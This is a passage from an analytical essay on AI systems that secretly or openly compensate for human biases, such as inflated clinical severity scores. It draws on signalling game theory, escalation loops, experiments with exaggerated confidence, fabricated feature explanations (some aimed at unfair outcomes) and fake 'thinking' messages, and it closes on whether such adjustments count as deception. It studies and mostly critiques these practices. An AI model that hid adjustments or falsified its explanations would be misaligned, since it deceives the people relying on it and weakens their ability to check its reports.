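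In the only other possible equilibrium outcome, both types make recommendations, the user ignores them, and each type gets 0.7. For this to hold, the user must also be ready to ignore raw data at least 87% of the time, so she must believe that an AI sending it has at most a 1 in 21 chance of being honest. That belief would be odd, because the honest AI gains by switching to raw data if she follows it more than 13% of the time, while the deceptive AI gains only if she follows it more than 62.5% of the time. Raw data should, if anything, make her less suspicious. All the players also do worse in this outcome than when both types send raw data.

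Swaminathan and Danks report that the honest AI makes a recommendation in 117 of 118 interactions and the deceptive AI in 44 of 59. They infer that AI systems prefer to help actively, and that users may come to distrust unfiltered data. Neither conclusion follows from the game. In its most plausible equilibrium, no AI makes a recommendation and the user trusts the data.

The payoffs are also a strange model of compensation. Swaminathan says she gave higher rewards to desirable outcomes, such as users following recommendations, yet both types of AI earn more when the user ignores a recommendation than when the user follows it. The user does better by ignoring the deceptive AI whatever it sends. The reported 8 was supposed to be a deception that improves the result when the doctor acts on it, but nothing in the table corresponds to that. Swaminathan also describes the AI as choosing whether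 to be honest, though a sender's type is normally fixed before the game starts. If the AI could choose and expected the user to follow raw data, it would choose honesty and earn 2 instead of 1.

### When both sides know that their aims differ

Economists have a better-tested model of what happens when a receiver knows that the sender wants something else. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a well-informed sender whose messages have no direct effect on either party and a receiver whose action affects them both. They showed that, in equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The ranges are more informative when the two want similar things. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and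 confirmed that the theorem itself is correct.

Course slides from Duke University (2025) illustrate the model with a firm. Shareholders want investment to match the firm's true prospects, and a manager who likes running a large company wants to invest more. The prospects, *m*, are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The shareholders choose an investment *y* and lose (*y* − *m*)². The manager wants 0.2 more than they do, so he loses (*y* − *m* − 0.2)².

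If the shareholders believed exact reports, a manager with prospects of 0.5 would claim 0.7 to get the investment he wanted. They know this, so they would not believe him, but they can believe a vaguer claim. Suppose the manager says only "low" when prospects are below 0.1 and "high" when they are above. The shareholders then invest the midpoint of the range he reports, which is 0.05 for "low" and 0.55 for "high". A manager with prospects of exactly 0.1 wants an investment of 0.3, which is equally far from both, so he has no preference. Below 0.1 he prefers the response to "low", and above it he prefers the response to "high", so he has no reason to lie.

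He cannot add a third message. Each range has to be 0.8 wider than the one below it, which is four times the gap between the two sides' aims. Three ranges would need a total length of more than 2.4, and only 1 is available. In general, *N* messages are possible only if 2 × gap × *N*(*N* − 1) is less than 1. A gap of 0.05 allows three messages and a gap of 0.01 allows seven. Once the gap reaches 0.25, the shareholders learn nothing. According to slides from Columbia University, every smaller number of messages is also an equilibrium, so even two parties with close aims can end up in one where the receiver ignores every message.

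This leaves both sides worse off. The shareholders' average loss is 0.061, not much better than the 0.083 they would suffer with no information at all, and the manager's is 0.101. If he always told the truth and they believed him, their loss would be zero and his would be 0.04, so he would gain by binding himself to honesty if he could. A hospital can make such a commitment by requiring honest scores and letting doctors check them.

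The surgeon who adds two points to every score is in a similar position to the shareholders. Two points out of 10 is a gap of 0.2. The software is designed to get her to do less, whereas the manager wanted more, so the dividing line moves to the other end of the scale. Suppose she is deciding how urgently to operate, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between her decision and the urgency that side aims for. Once she knows the software's aim, it can credibly tell her only whether a patient's score is above or below 9. For most patients, she then learns only that the score is below 9, instead of getting a specific score out of 10.

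The human might even prefer to give up the decision. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, cites Wouter Dessein's finding that a decision-maker should let the better-informed party decide unless their aims differ widely. In the example, shareholders would lose 0.04 if they let the manager decide and 0.061 if they listened to him and decided for themselves. Swaminathan and Danks favour compensation partly because it leaves the human in charge, but if she sees through the compensation, she may be better off handing over the decision.

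None of this applies directly to the emergency doctor, because she wants the outcome the software is designed to produce. The gap is therefore zero, and exact reports remain possible. Her case depends instead on how she learns.

### How reports climb to the top of the scale

Suppose the emergency doctor underrates patients, treating each one as two points less ill than the score she believes is accurate. A man arrives with a true severity of 4. The software reports 6, and she acts on 4. After some months she notices that patients are about two points less ill than their reported scores, so she starts subtracting those two points as well as her usual two. The software, which learns from her decisions, raises its reports to compensate.

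| What changes | She takes off | The software reports | She acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software allows for her habit | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| She discounts 2 points of inflation | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| The software adjusts | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| She discounts 4 points of inflation | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| The software adjusts again | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| She discounts 6 points of inflation | 8 | 10 | 2 |

The next report would have to be 12, and the scale stops at 10.

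The escalation doesn't harm this man, who should go home anyway, but it is much worse for sicker patients. By the time patients with a true severity of 4 report 10, so does everyone more ill. If the doctor takes six points off every 10, she acts on 4 and sends all of these patients home, including one whose true severity is 9. She would probably notice something wrong before that. If she works out that a 10 now means anything from 4 to 10, she might assume the average, 7, take off her usual two points and admit everyone, including the man at 4, who doesn't need a bed. Either way, the score no longer helps her tell these patients apart.

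Kartik's model explains why neither side can easily stop. It adds a cost of lying to the situation that Sobel and Crawford studied, and this cost grows faster as the lie gets bigger. The sender still almost always exaggerates, but the receiver expects this and adjusts, so she is not systematically fooled. A sender who reported honestly would do worse, because the receiver would discount that report too and conclude that the truth was lower than it is. Kartik compares this to analysts at brokerage firms, who tend to inflate their share recommendations when their firm has an underwriting relationship with the company.

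A hospital that suddenly switched off the adjustments would face the same problem. If the doctor has learned to take off four points, she will treat an unadjusted 6 as a 2, which is two points lower than before the hospital began compensating. The hospital would have to tell her about the change, and she would have to believe it.

In Kartik's model, a larger penalty for lying brings reports closer to the truth. A developer can include a similar penalty for false reports in the software's reward. But however large the penalty, some senders with the highest true values still send the same messages as each other, because they have no room to exaggerate. Earlier work by Kartik and others found that reports can reveal the truth completely if the scale has no upper limit.

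Whether escalation starts depends on why the doctor lowers the scores. If she takes off two points because she thinks the software exaggerates, the software's adjustment makes her right, and the reports stay where they are. Escalation starts if she underrates the patients themselves, because better information about the scores doesn't correct that error.

It also starts if the doctor has a different goal, like the surgeon whose software reports a patient at 5 as a 3. When she realises that the scores are two points low, she adds four, so the software has to report 1. When she adds six, the software can't report a score low enough to offset it, and she operates.

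A developer could limit each adjustment to two points, which would stop the reported scores from climbing. But suppose a patient at 6 needs a bed. The software reports 8, the doctor takes off two points for inflation and two out of habit, and she acts on 4. She would also have acted on 4 if the software had reported unadjusted scores from the start. The hospital has gained nothing from compensating, and its doctor now knows that the scores are altered.

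### Discovery and lost trust

Swaminathan and Danks warn of a similar loop. A user called Alice keeps falling short of her goals because the AI is steering her towards different ones. She becomes frustrated and tries harder, so the AI compensates more, and she changes her behaviour again. This can happen without Alice knowing about the compensation. They expect the loop to end when she realises what the AI is doing.

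Swaminathan and Danks's warning about trust also depends on the human noticing the compensation. They note that among people, more social compensation goes with less trust. But that research looked at compensation teammates could see, so they add that hidden compensation may do no damage while it stays hidden. Escalation makes it harder to hide. A doctor who might miss scores that run two points high will notice when every patient on the ward gets a 10. Swaminathan and Danks argue for these warnings but do not test them in an experiment.

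If a user discovers the compensation, the harm depends on what she does next. Suppose a doctor sees 1,000 patients a month, spread evenly over the scores from 1 to 10. With honest scores she gets the 200 patients at 5 and 6 wrong, and perfect compensation prevents all 200 errors. If she finds out, she stops looking at the scores, and her unaided judgement gets 300 patients wrong. Compared with honest scores, each month of secrecy then prevents 200 wrong decisions, and each month after discovery adds 100. Compensation therefore reduces her total errors only if the secret lasts for more than a third of the time she uses the system. The secret would have to last even longer for compensation to prevent more errors than a warning that prevented some of the 200.

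She may also keep using the software and try to get around it. Swaminathan and Danks point out that people who use recommender systems often change their behaviour to get the result they want. A surgeon who knows that her software understates severity could enter worse symptoms than the patient has. The software would then be working from false data, which is harder to repair than a false score because removing the adjustment would no longer recover an honest estimate.

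### Experiments on mutual adaptation

Analyzing these loops theoretically requires assumptions about how people adapt. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) write critically that earlier work, including a 2017 model of human-robot collaboration by Stefanos Nikolaidis and colleagues, often assumed how people adapt instead of testing it. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden ran three experiments, each with 20 different people.

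Each participant moved a mouse or a finger to try to make a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on the participant's action, *h*, and on a hidden action by the machine, *m*. The machine had a different cost function, ½*m*² − *hm* + *h*², so its best response to any *h* was to match it, and its cost was lowest when both actions were zero. The participant's ideal was a different pair of actions, so the two sides' goals were only partly aligned.

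In the simplest experiment, the machine moved step by step towards its best response, at one of seven speeds. Play settled near a Nash equilibrium when the machine moved slowly, and near a Stackelberg equilibrium with the human as leader when it moved fast. A Stackelberg leader chooses first, knowing how the other side will respond. A slow machine seems fixed, so people adjust to its current behaviour. A fast one reacts to each movement while they are still exploring, so they can learn to use its reactions. Participants did better against the fast machine.

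In another experiment, the machine estimated how its human partner responded to it. It played a rule for responding to the human, changed the rule by a constant amount, and compared the human's behaviour in the two trials. It then chose the best rule for itself based on that estimate. The participants changed their own behaviour in return, which moved the result in their favour at the machine's expense, so modelling the human was not enough to give the machine an advantage.

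The remaining experiment, in which the machine changed how strongly it reacted to the human, is the most relevant to compensation. The machine tried two slightly different strengths and moved towards the one that gave it the lower cost. Over ten rounds, play moved towards the machine's ideal at the human's expense, and the machine's final costs were not significantly different from the lowest possible. The participants were still choosing well given how the machine responded to them, but its responses had made their best choice the one that suited the machine.

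The machine never estimated what the participants wanted. A hospital's software might therefore learn to steer a surgeon without anything its developers would recognise as an estimate of her bias, which would make the compensation harder to find in an inspection. But the game was very different from surgery in a hospital. The machine sent no messages, so it could not lie, and the participants had no goals beyond shrinking a bar. Chasnov and colleagues point out that a person who reasoned about the machine's rule could reduce its advantage, though the machine could then reason one step further, but they didn't observe this.

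A follow-up study, *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024), changed what people could see. Thirty people recruited online played each version of a similar game, with 25-second trials and five speeds of adaptation. Some participants saw a circle whose size showed their current cost. Others saw a grid of 49 shaded dots around the cursor, which also showed what their cost would be if they moved slightly in any direction.

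With the circle, the earlier result held up. As the AI adapted faster, play moved from the Nash equilibrium towards the Stackelberg equilibrium, and people's costs fell. With the grid, play followed the same pattern but stayed closer to the Nash equilibrium, so the extra information kept people further from the outcome that was better for them. Isa and colleagues suggest this happened because the grid was accurate only for the AI's current action. It showed people where a move would help if that action stayed fixed, but the AI kept changing it. A warning to a doctor could mislead in the same way if it includes how far off her past readings were but leaves out that the software is about to change its scores in response to her.

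Mutual adaptation can also settle quickly. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* describes a robot that estimates what a person is trying to do and adjusts its help. Twenty people each completed five two-minute trials with its assistance. For one representative participant, the robot's estimates rose and then stabilised after about 20 seconds. The robot's purpose was to assist, which may matter more than its speed. The loops that escalate to the end of the scale involve either conflicting goals or an error that persists despite learning.

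This suggests that a system should find out whether its partner adapts before it decides how to respond. Suppose a navigation device finds a route that takes 10 minutes, but the driver prefers one that takes 12. Arguing for the faster route adds a minute, so the journey takes 11 minutes if she gives way and 13 if she refuses. Arguing therefore shortens the average journey if she gives way more than half the time. The device can learn how often she does from earlier trips, then keep arguing with a flexible driver and leave a stubborn one alone. It can do this openly. A hospital could decide in the same way which doctors to warn and which to pair with a colleague.

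### Simulated people who hate losing

The participants in the bar game played it well, but people are less reliable when choices involve risk. In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) ask whether that gives AI systems an advantage over people. They use simulated humans instead of real participants, and model them with prospect theory, in which people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, feel losses more strongly than gains, and give too much weight to small probabilities. With the usual settings, a gain of 10 has a value of about 7.6 and a loss of 10 has a value of about −17.1. The AI maximises its average reward.

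The simulated humans come in two kinds. One learns by trial and error, as the AI does. The other knows all the payoffs and picks its action assuming that the opponent will then respond as well as possible. Waldner and colleagues paired the three kinds of player in seven simple games, in runs of 50,000 rounds.

The AI had no general advantage over the learning human. In Matching Pennies, where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, the AI played erratically and lost ground in the version without memory. When players could remember the last two rounds, their rewards were nearly even. In Chicken, where each player does best if the other gives way and both do very badly if neither does, neither player clearly won.

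The learning human did badly in Battle of the Sexes. Two players each prefer a different activity, and they score only if they choose the same one, with 3 points for the player who prefers it and 2 for the other. In the version without memory, the learning human usually gave in and took the 2, but in some settings it chose the other activity about 10% of the time and got nothing. Waldner and colleagues attribute these choices to the reference point. When both options are far above it, the difference between them seems small, so the simulated human treats a clearly worse option as nearly as good.

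They present the model as an early framework, not a prediction of how people will behave. Its AI also competes with the human, whereas compensating software is meant to improve a joint result. But one pattern fits the bar game well. The simulated human that knew the payoffs acted as a Stackelberg leader. It never adjusted to its opponent, so the learners had to adjust to it, and in Battle of the Sexes it got its preferred activity against every learner. When two such players met, each chose as if the other would give way. They got nothing in Battle of the Sexes, and in Chicken they crashed round after round, losing 10 points each.

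## What experiments show about each approach

Experiments in which people shrink bars on a screen show how two parties adapt to each other, but not how well a doctor decides with adjusted advice. Other researchers have tested that more directly by giving people decisions to make and varying what an AI system shows them. Most recruited participants online and asked each to make 10 to 50 decisions. Such short sessions give users little time to work out what the system is doing, so the results mostly describe new users.

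### Compensation that leaves the estimate alone

An AI system can compensate for a bias by choosing when to explain itself. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this on laypeople answering science questions and on doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. In each of 30 cases, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

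Doctors' trust in the AI acted like a bias that could change direction from case to case. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

To offset this, the AI added a few sentences supporting its answer whenever trust fell below 5, and reasons it might be wrong whenever trust rose above 8. In cases where the participant and the AI initially disagreed, the supporting explanations improved final accuracy by 10 to 19% at low trust, and the counter-explanations improved it by 8 to 20% at high trust. Timing mattered, since doctors who saw a supporting explanation with every case did worse than doctors who never saw one.

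The AI's answer and stated confidence stayed the same throughout, so its reports were not adjusted, but they were one-sided. A distrustful doctor saw only arguments for the AI's diagnosis, even when the diagnosis was wrong.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested a small deception. When trust was low, users saw a ten-second message saying the AI was thinking, although it was doing no extra reasoning. The message did not improve decisions, though making users wait ten seconds before answering when their trust was high did. One failed message is weak evidence against deception in general, but it shows that deceiving users does not necessarily help them decide better.

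Each condition had only 30 laypeople or 20 doctors. The method also relied on participants reporting their trust after every case, which emergency doctors would not keep doing for long. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from behaviour alone, their estimates were not accurate enough to identify when trust was high or low.

Other work shows the same gap between what a system could do with perfect knowledge of its user and what it can do in practice. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) puts the possible gains from raising or lowering users' self-confidence at around 50%. That figure comes from a scenario analysis, not a trial, and it assumes perfect control over how confident people feel, which the paper calls unrealistic.

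### Recommendations built around the user

In a larger experiment, described in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) adapted the recommendation itself and told users how they had adapted it. They asked 1,083 people to make 25 imaginary hiring decisions. Participants knew which role each applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type. All the engineering applicants were good, compared with 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants.

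Participants without recommendations were right 69.5% of the time. They lost some accuracy through a predictable error, because they tended to hire each group about as often as its members were good. If 60% of sales applicants are good, someone who hires a random 60% of them is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while someone who hires all of them is right 60% of the time.

One algorithm recommended hiring a personality type if at least half of its applicants were good. With this advice, participants were right 76.2% of the time, about what the algorithm could achieve alone. A second algorithm left engineers out of its calculation, on the assumption that participants would hire them anyway. It therefore recommended against one personality type that the first favoured. With this advice, participants were right 81.6% of the time, better than either people or the algorithm alone.

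The second algorithm compensated for how people would use it. "Don't hire" was good advice for someone who would ignore it when the applicant was an engineer, even though it was not the algorithm's best prediction for an average applicant of that type. Participants could see the full rule on the screen beside every decision, and they usually overrode the algorithm in the right cases.

Disclosure only helps if people understand it. Of the 961 participants who received recommendations, 376 got at least one question about their algorithm wrong. The differences between algorithms were clearer among those who answered every question correctly, and mostly not significant among the rest. The task was also artificial, since the researchers knew exactly how role, personality and ability were related.

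McLaughlin and Spiess derive a rule, which they describe as learning from mistakes, for designers who have only records of past decisions. Suppose that sending home a sick patient is four times as bad as admitting a well one. In the simplest version of the rule, the software recommends admission for a given kind of patient if at least one in five of the patients of that kind whom doctors sent home needed a bed. It makes no recommendation if none would be a clear improvement. The rule assumes that a doctor is at least as likely to follow a recommendation when she would otherwise have been wrong as when she would have been right. That seems reasonable for a doctor who is unsure, but less so for one with a settled habit.

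### Altered confidence and altered explanations

The evidence for adjusted reports goes back to *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022). They noted that people who had already answered a question changed their response only about half the time after seeing advice. To offset this neglect, they made the advice look more confident than it was.

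Vodrahalli and colleagues exaggerate the AI's stated confidence by multiplying the odds behind it, without changing the recommended answer. If the AI is 60% confident, the odds that it is right are 1.5 to 1, and multiplying them by 2.7 raises the displayed confidence to 80%. They trained a model of how people respond to advice and used it to find the amount of exaggeration that should produce the most accurate final answers.

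They then tested the exaggerated advice on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, spotting sarcasm and guessing incomes. They recruited 50 Americans for each task and showed each person advice with either honest or exaggerated confidence. Exaggeration raised accuracy in nearly all the tasks. When they repeated the first two tasks in Britain, it raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The improvement was statistically significant when they combined the data from both countries.

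The conditions favoured exaggeration because the advice was more accurate than the people receiving it. On paintings, the advice was right about 90% of the time, while people alone were right 64% of the time. If the advice and the people made mistakes independently, the advice would be right in about 84% of their disagreements, so almost anything that made people follow it would help. On sarcasm, the advice was right 78% of the time and people 73%, so under the same assumption it would be right in only 57% of disagreements. The same exaggeration would do harm if the user were more accurate than the AI.

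The participants also never learned which answers were right, so they could not discover that the advice was overconfident. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that the method can mislead users and say it is not currently suitable for practical use. They also note that they treated each person's behaviour as fixed, although people may adapt.

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, went further and altered the AI's explanations. Many systems explain a recommendation by scoring how far each feature, such as a defendant's age or prior offences, pushed the prediction up or down. Li and Yin trained a model on how 272 people responded to such explanations. For each case, they then adjusted random scores until the model predicted that a person would make the decision Li and Yin wanted. The scores still had to add up to the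 AI's recommendation, but they no longer described how the AI had reached it.

When the target was an accurate decision, participants who saw the false explanations judged incomes, reoffending and biased text more accurately than people who saw explanations from two standard methods. Accuracy did not improve significantly in a fourth task, detecting toxic text, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

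Li and Yin also used the same technique with targets that disadvantaged particular groups, such as predicting that black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. Participants' decisions became significantly less fair in three of the four tasks, with a borderline result in the fourth. Participants did not rate the false explanations as less transparent, useful or trustworthy than the real ones, whether the manipulation was well-meant or harmful. Ratings only indirectly test whether people notice a manipulation, since a person can find an explanation useful and still doubt it. Even so, a hospital could not count on its doctors to tell a well-meant manipulation from a harmful one.

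These studies show that hidden compensation can improve decisions, at least during an online session. Neither included a group that received honest advice along with a warning about the error, so the improvement over honest advice alone doesn't show whether secrecy was needed.

### What feedback teaches

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested what happens when people find out how often an AI is right. They told 200 participants that an AI was judging which colour of moving dot was most common, and asked them to guess each time whether it was correct. In fact there were equal numbers of each colour, so the only useful clue was the AI's stated confidence. The AI was right half the time, and participants saw the result after every guess.

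In one version the AI was overconfident, typically stating about 88% confidence when it was right and 50% when it was wrong. Participants accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials but only 19% in the last ten of 50. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 87%, almost the same as the 86% that another group reached with a calibrated AI.

This result counts against exaggerated confidence as a lasting remedy. If users see results and learn to discount the exaggeration, they end up trusting the AI about as much as if it had stated its confidence honestly. The result is more favorable to open correction, because feedback alone removed a measurable bias. Li and Steyvers estimate that participants initially read a stated confidence of 50% as a 65% chance of being right. In their model, people revise this reading after each case in proportion to their surprise. Someone who expects a 65% chance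 of success lowers her trust more when the AI fails than she raises it when the AI succeeds, and this continues until her expectations match its record.

The pattern was hardest to learn when the AI was more often right at low confidence than at high confidence. Accuracy reached only 69%, and 44% of participants did not learn the pattern well enough to be right more than 60% of the time in the later trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other versions. A steady two-point inflation of severity scores is more like the easier versions.

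But these participants had no evidence of their own to weigh against the AI's, whereas a doctor has examined the patient. She may learn how reliable the score is and still prefer her own impression. She also gets feedback late.

Experience without feedback seems to teach much less. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The first three figures were all wrong for some participants and all right for others. This made no meaningful difference to how well they checked the next seven. Participants had to spot the early errors for themselves, and many presumably missed them.

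Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to disagree. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one. Those who had to enter corrections flagged fewer figures and missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no lower. It was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics.

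People corrected the AI in this experiment, so it does not test AI correction as a response to human bias. It is still relevant to how such correction should be designed. If the hospital makes the doctor write a justification whenever she rejects a warning, she may accept more warnings, including bad ones, to avoid the typing. In the experiment, a bonus for the most accurate checkers did not help either.

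An AI system that argues its case may not need such pressure. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. A system that persuasive might succeed where an ordinary warning fails. But raising more donations doesn't show that it improved anyone's judgment, and the same skill could talk a doctor out of a sound habit. Correcting a doctor openly can still do harm if she can't argue back effectively.

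The emergency doctor would receive a record of her own past errors when she was about to repeat one. None of these studies tested this. The feedback experiment makes it plausible that this would work, but cannot show how much it would help.

### When honest advice makes things worse

The control groups in these experiments show what deference achieves. In the first data Vodrahalli and colleagues collected, honest advice raised people's accuracy on paintings from 64% to 76%, a large gain but still well short of the advice's own 90%. Such a shortfall is not unusual. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a 2021 review of 53 articles that compared people, algorithms, and people assisted by algorithms. The assisted people did best in only 16 of them.

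*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation. The benefit of giving a person an AI's estimate is the value of the new information in it, minus a penalty for using it badly. The value is how much the information would reduce the person's expected error if they used it perfectly, which can't be negative because they could ignore it. The penalty can be larger than the value, in which case honest advice makes the person's decisions worse.

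The misuse they study is neglect of overlap, as when a doctor counts the same blood test twice. A small example shows how much depends on what the AI knows. Suppose a doctor has two readings of how severe a patient's illness is, A and B, with independent errors and an average squared error of 1 each. Averaging them halves the error to 0.5. She then receives the AI's estimate and combines it with her own as if the two shared no evidence, weighting each according to how many readings it is based on.

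| Readings the AI uses | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| B and C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| A, B, C and D | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

In the top row, the AI has no information that the doctor lacks, and its estimate makes her less accurate because it leads her to give B too much weight. In the middle row, the new reading helps more than the double counting hurts, so the pair is more accurate than either alone. In the bottom row, the AI already has all the doctor's information, so she can only distort its estimate.

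Amin and colleagues show that the effect of AI assistance depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. When the overlap is low, even someone who double-counts the shared information benefits from the AI, until the AI becomes so good that it should decide alone. When the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes her decisions worse, a stronger one improves them, and a very strong one does better without her. When the overlap is high, having the two work together is never best. If AI keeps improving but people do not get better at using it, letting the AI decide alone eventually becomes the best option in every case.

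This analysis is theoretical and covers only one bias, but it helps in choosing a response to that bias. In the middle row, a compensating system could secretly give C three times the weight of B in its estimate, knowing that the doctor already has B. That would cut the error from 0.38 to 0.34. An open system could report C alone and say that it has left out the test she has seen. If she then weighted all three readings equally, the error would fall to 0.33, the lowest possible. The honest message works better here because the doctor learns how to use the information it contains.

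Honest advice also does little for users who don't check it. In the emissions experiment, people caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. Participants with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did, though fewer than half of the participants completed the attitude survey behind this finding.

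Deference can strengthen a bias if the system learns from the people it advises. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot, whose research Beck and colleagues cite, found this kind of amplification, for example in the experiment with happy and sad faces. A hospital that retrains its software on its doctors' past decisions, and then defers to them, risks amplifying their biases in the same way. The software's "honest estimate" would gradually come to include the error that the doctor is supposed to catch.

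### What people like in a partner

Users may not want the approach that performs best. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Karny and colleagues, 2025), people played a game with an AI agent, each steering an avatar to intercept moving targets for a shared score. One agent ignored the human and went after points as efficiently as it could. Four others adjusted their play, for example by keeping to a different area or avoiding targets the human was chasing.

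People disliked the efficient agent. Given a choice between two agents they had just played with, they picked it only 20% of the time when targets were scarce and 23% when they were plentiful. The most popular agents won 67% and 68% of their comparisons. This preference did little harm to team scores. When targets were scarce, the efficient agent's teams scored highest, but teams with one of the considerate agents came close. When targets were plentiful, teams with that considerate agent scored slightly higher than the efficient agent's teams, though the difference was not significant.

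Neither the human's score nor the AI's strongly predicted which agent people chose. People preferred agents whose scores were closer to their own, and when targets were scarce, they disliked agents that took targets the person was already chasing. Mayer, Karny and colleagues conclude that people want to contribute meaningfully to the team.

The considerate agents compensated openly, through their actions. A doctor whose software made hidden adjustments might be just as content, since she would believe that her judgement was producing the good results. But she would be contributing less than she felt she was, and the game can't show whether she would mind if she found out. It does suggest that hospitals shouldn't choose between approaches by asking doctors which software they like best.

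### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares an open correction with a hidden adjustment for the same bias in the same task. The rehabilitation research comes closest. It tested distorted feedback with and without advance notice but did not compare that feedback with an honest warning.

A suitable trial could use simulated emergency patients whose true severity the researchers know. Each doctor would first see honest scores, so that the researchers could measure her bias. They would then assign doctors at random to one of four groups:

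- honest scores
- honest scores with a warning based on the doctor's own errors
- secretly adjusted scores
- the same adjusted scores with an explanation that they allow for her habit

Comparing the fourth group with the third separates the effect of the adjustment from the effect of hiding it. If the fourth group does as well as the third, hiding the adjustment has no added benefit.

The trial would need several hundred cases per doctor to give each a chance to adapt, with realistic delays before they learn what happened to their patients. The researchers should count unnecessary admissions as well as missed ones. Near the end, they would need to switch everyone to unadjusted scores without warnings, as if the doctors had moved to another hospital, to find out who had learned to interpret a score.

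Finally, they would tell the third group about the adjustments and observe how the doctors responded. People do not always change their decisions after such a disclosure. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants who had chosen a book later learned which products were sponsored. The share who kept their choice fell by 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on how the products had been promoted. A doctor has more reason to react because she will keep using the same software.

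Such a trial would have to be much larger than most of those so far. In the hiring experiment, participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. With that much variation, a trial would need about 295 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two groups. With 20 doctors per group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. Measuring each doctor repeatedly would reduce these numbers somewhat.

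If the warned doctors caught up with the secretly adjusted group within a few hundred cases, there would be little reason for secrecy in cases like hers. If they never caught up, and the advantage of hidden adjustment remained after it was discovered, Swaminathan and Danks would have the evidence they now lack for their claim that open methods fail.

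## Whether compensation is deception, manipulation or paternalism

If such a trial found that doctors sent the fewest sick patients home when given secretly adjusted scores, a hospital would still have to ask whether it was wronging its doctors. A critic could say that reporting an 8 deceives the doctor, manipulates her or treats her paternalistically. Philosophers define each of these terms in several ways, and whether the criticism is right often depends on the definition.

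### Deception

In their April 2024 paper, Swaminathan and Danks describe deception as inducing false beliefs, almost always against the interests of the person deceived. Swaminathan's thesis starts from a stricter definition, in which the deceiver aims to make the other person act against her own best interests, for the deceiver's benefit. Reporting the 8 can't be deception in this sense, because the emergency doctor wants to admit patients who are ill enough and the 8 helps her do it.

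The thesis's working definition of deception requires only that the system cause false beliefs to help the human-AI team succeed, so a well-meant 8 counts as deception if it gives the doctor a false belief. But this definition leaves out much of what people ordinarily call deception. The thesis calls CICERO's lies in Diplomacy deception, for example, but they don't clearly meet its definition, because CICERO lied to beat the other players, not to help a team succeed.

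If deception must harm the person deceived, nobody can deceive for a good cause, and the hospital can clear itself of deception by choosing its words. A more useful definition leaves out the motive, so that we can then ask whether a good motive excuses the deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* similarly separates what lying and deceiving are from whether they are wrong. The definitions are still disputed. *Lying and Deception* gives the standard view that a liar says what she believes to be false and intends to deceive, but adds that several philosophers now think the intention is unnecessary.

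Software may not believe or intend anything, though Swaminathan argues that it can, appealing to functionalism, the theory that a mental state depends on the role it plays, not what it is made of. The hospital case doesn't depend on this theory, because the developers who wrote the rule that displays a calculated 6 as an 8 intend the doctor to take the 8 for the software's estimate. If a learning system arrived at the adjustment by itself, nobody intended it at first, but developers who discover it and leave it running have chosen it.

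Whether the 8 gives the doctor a false belief depends on why she subtracts two points. Suppose three doctors have this habit, and the software shows each of them an 8 for a patient it correctly scores at 6.

| Why she takes off two points | What she believes about the patient | What she believes the software found |
|---|---|---|
| She still reads scores on her old hospital's scale, which ran two points higher | He is at 6 | He is at 6 |
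| She thinks the software's estimates are two points too high | He is at 6 | He is at 8 |
| She believes the scores but is reluctant to admit anyone below 7 | He is at 8 | He is at 8 |

For the doctor who uses the old scale, the 8 is a translation, like giving an American the temperature in Fahrenheit. Her beliefs are true, so the software has not deceived her, although it may mislead a nurse who reads the same record. The software has deceived the reluctant doctor, who admits the patient because she thinks he is sicker than he is.

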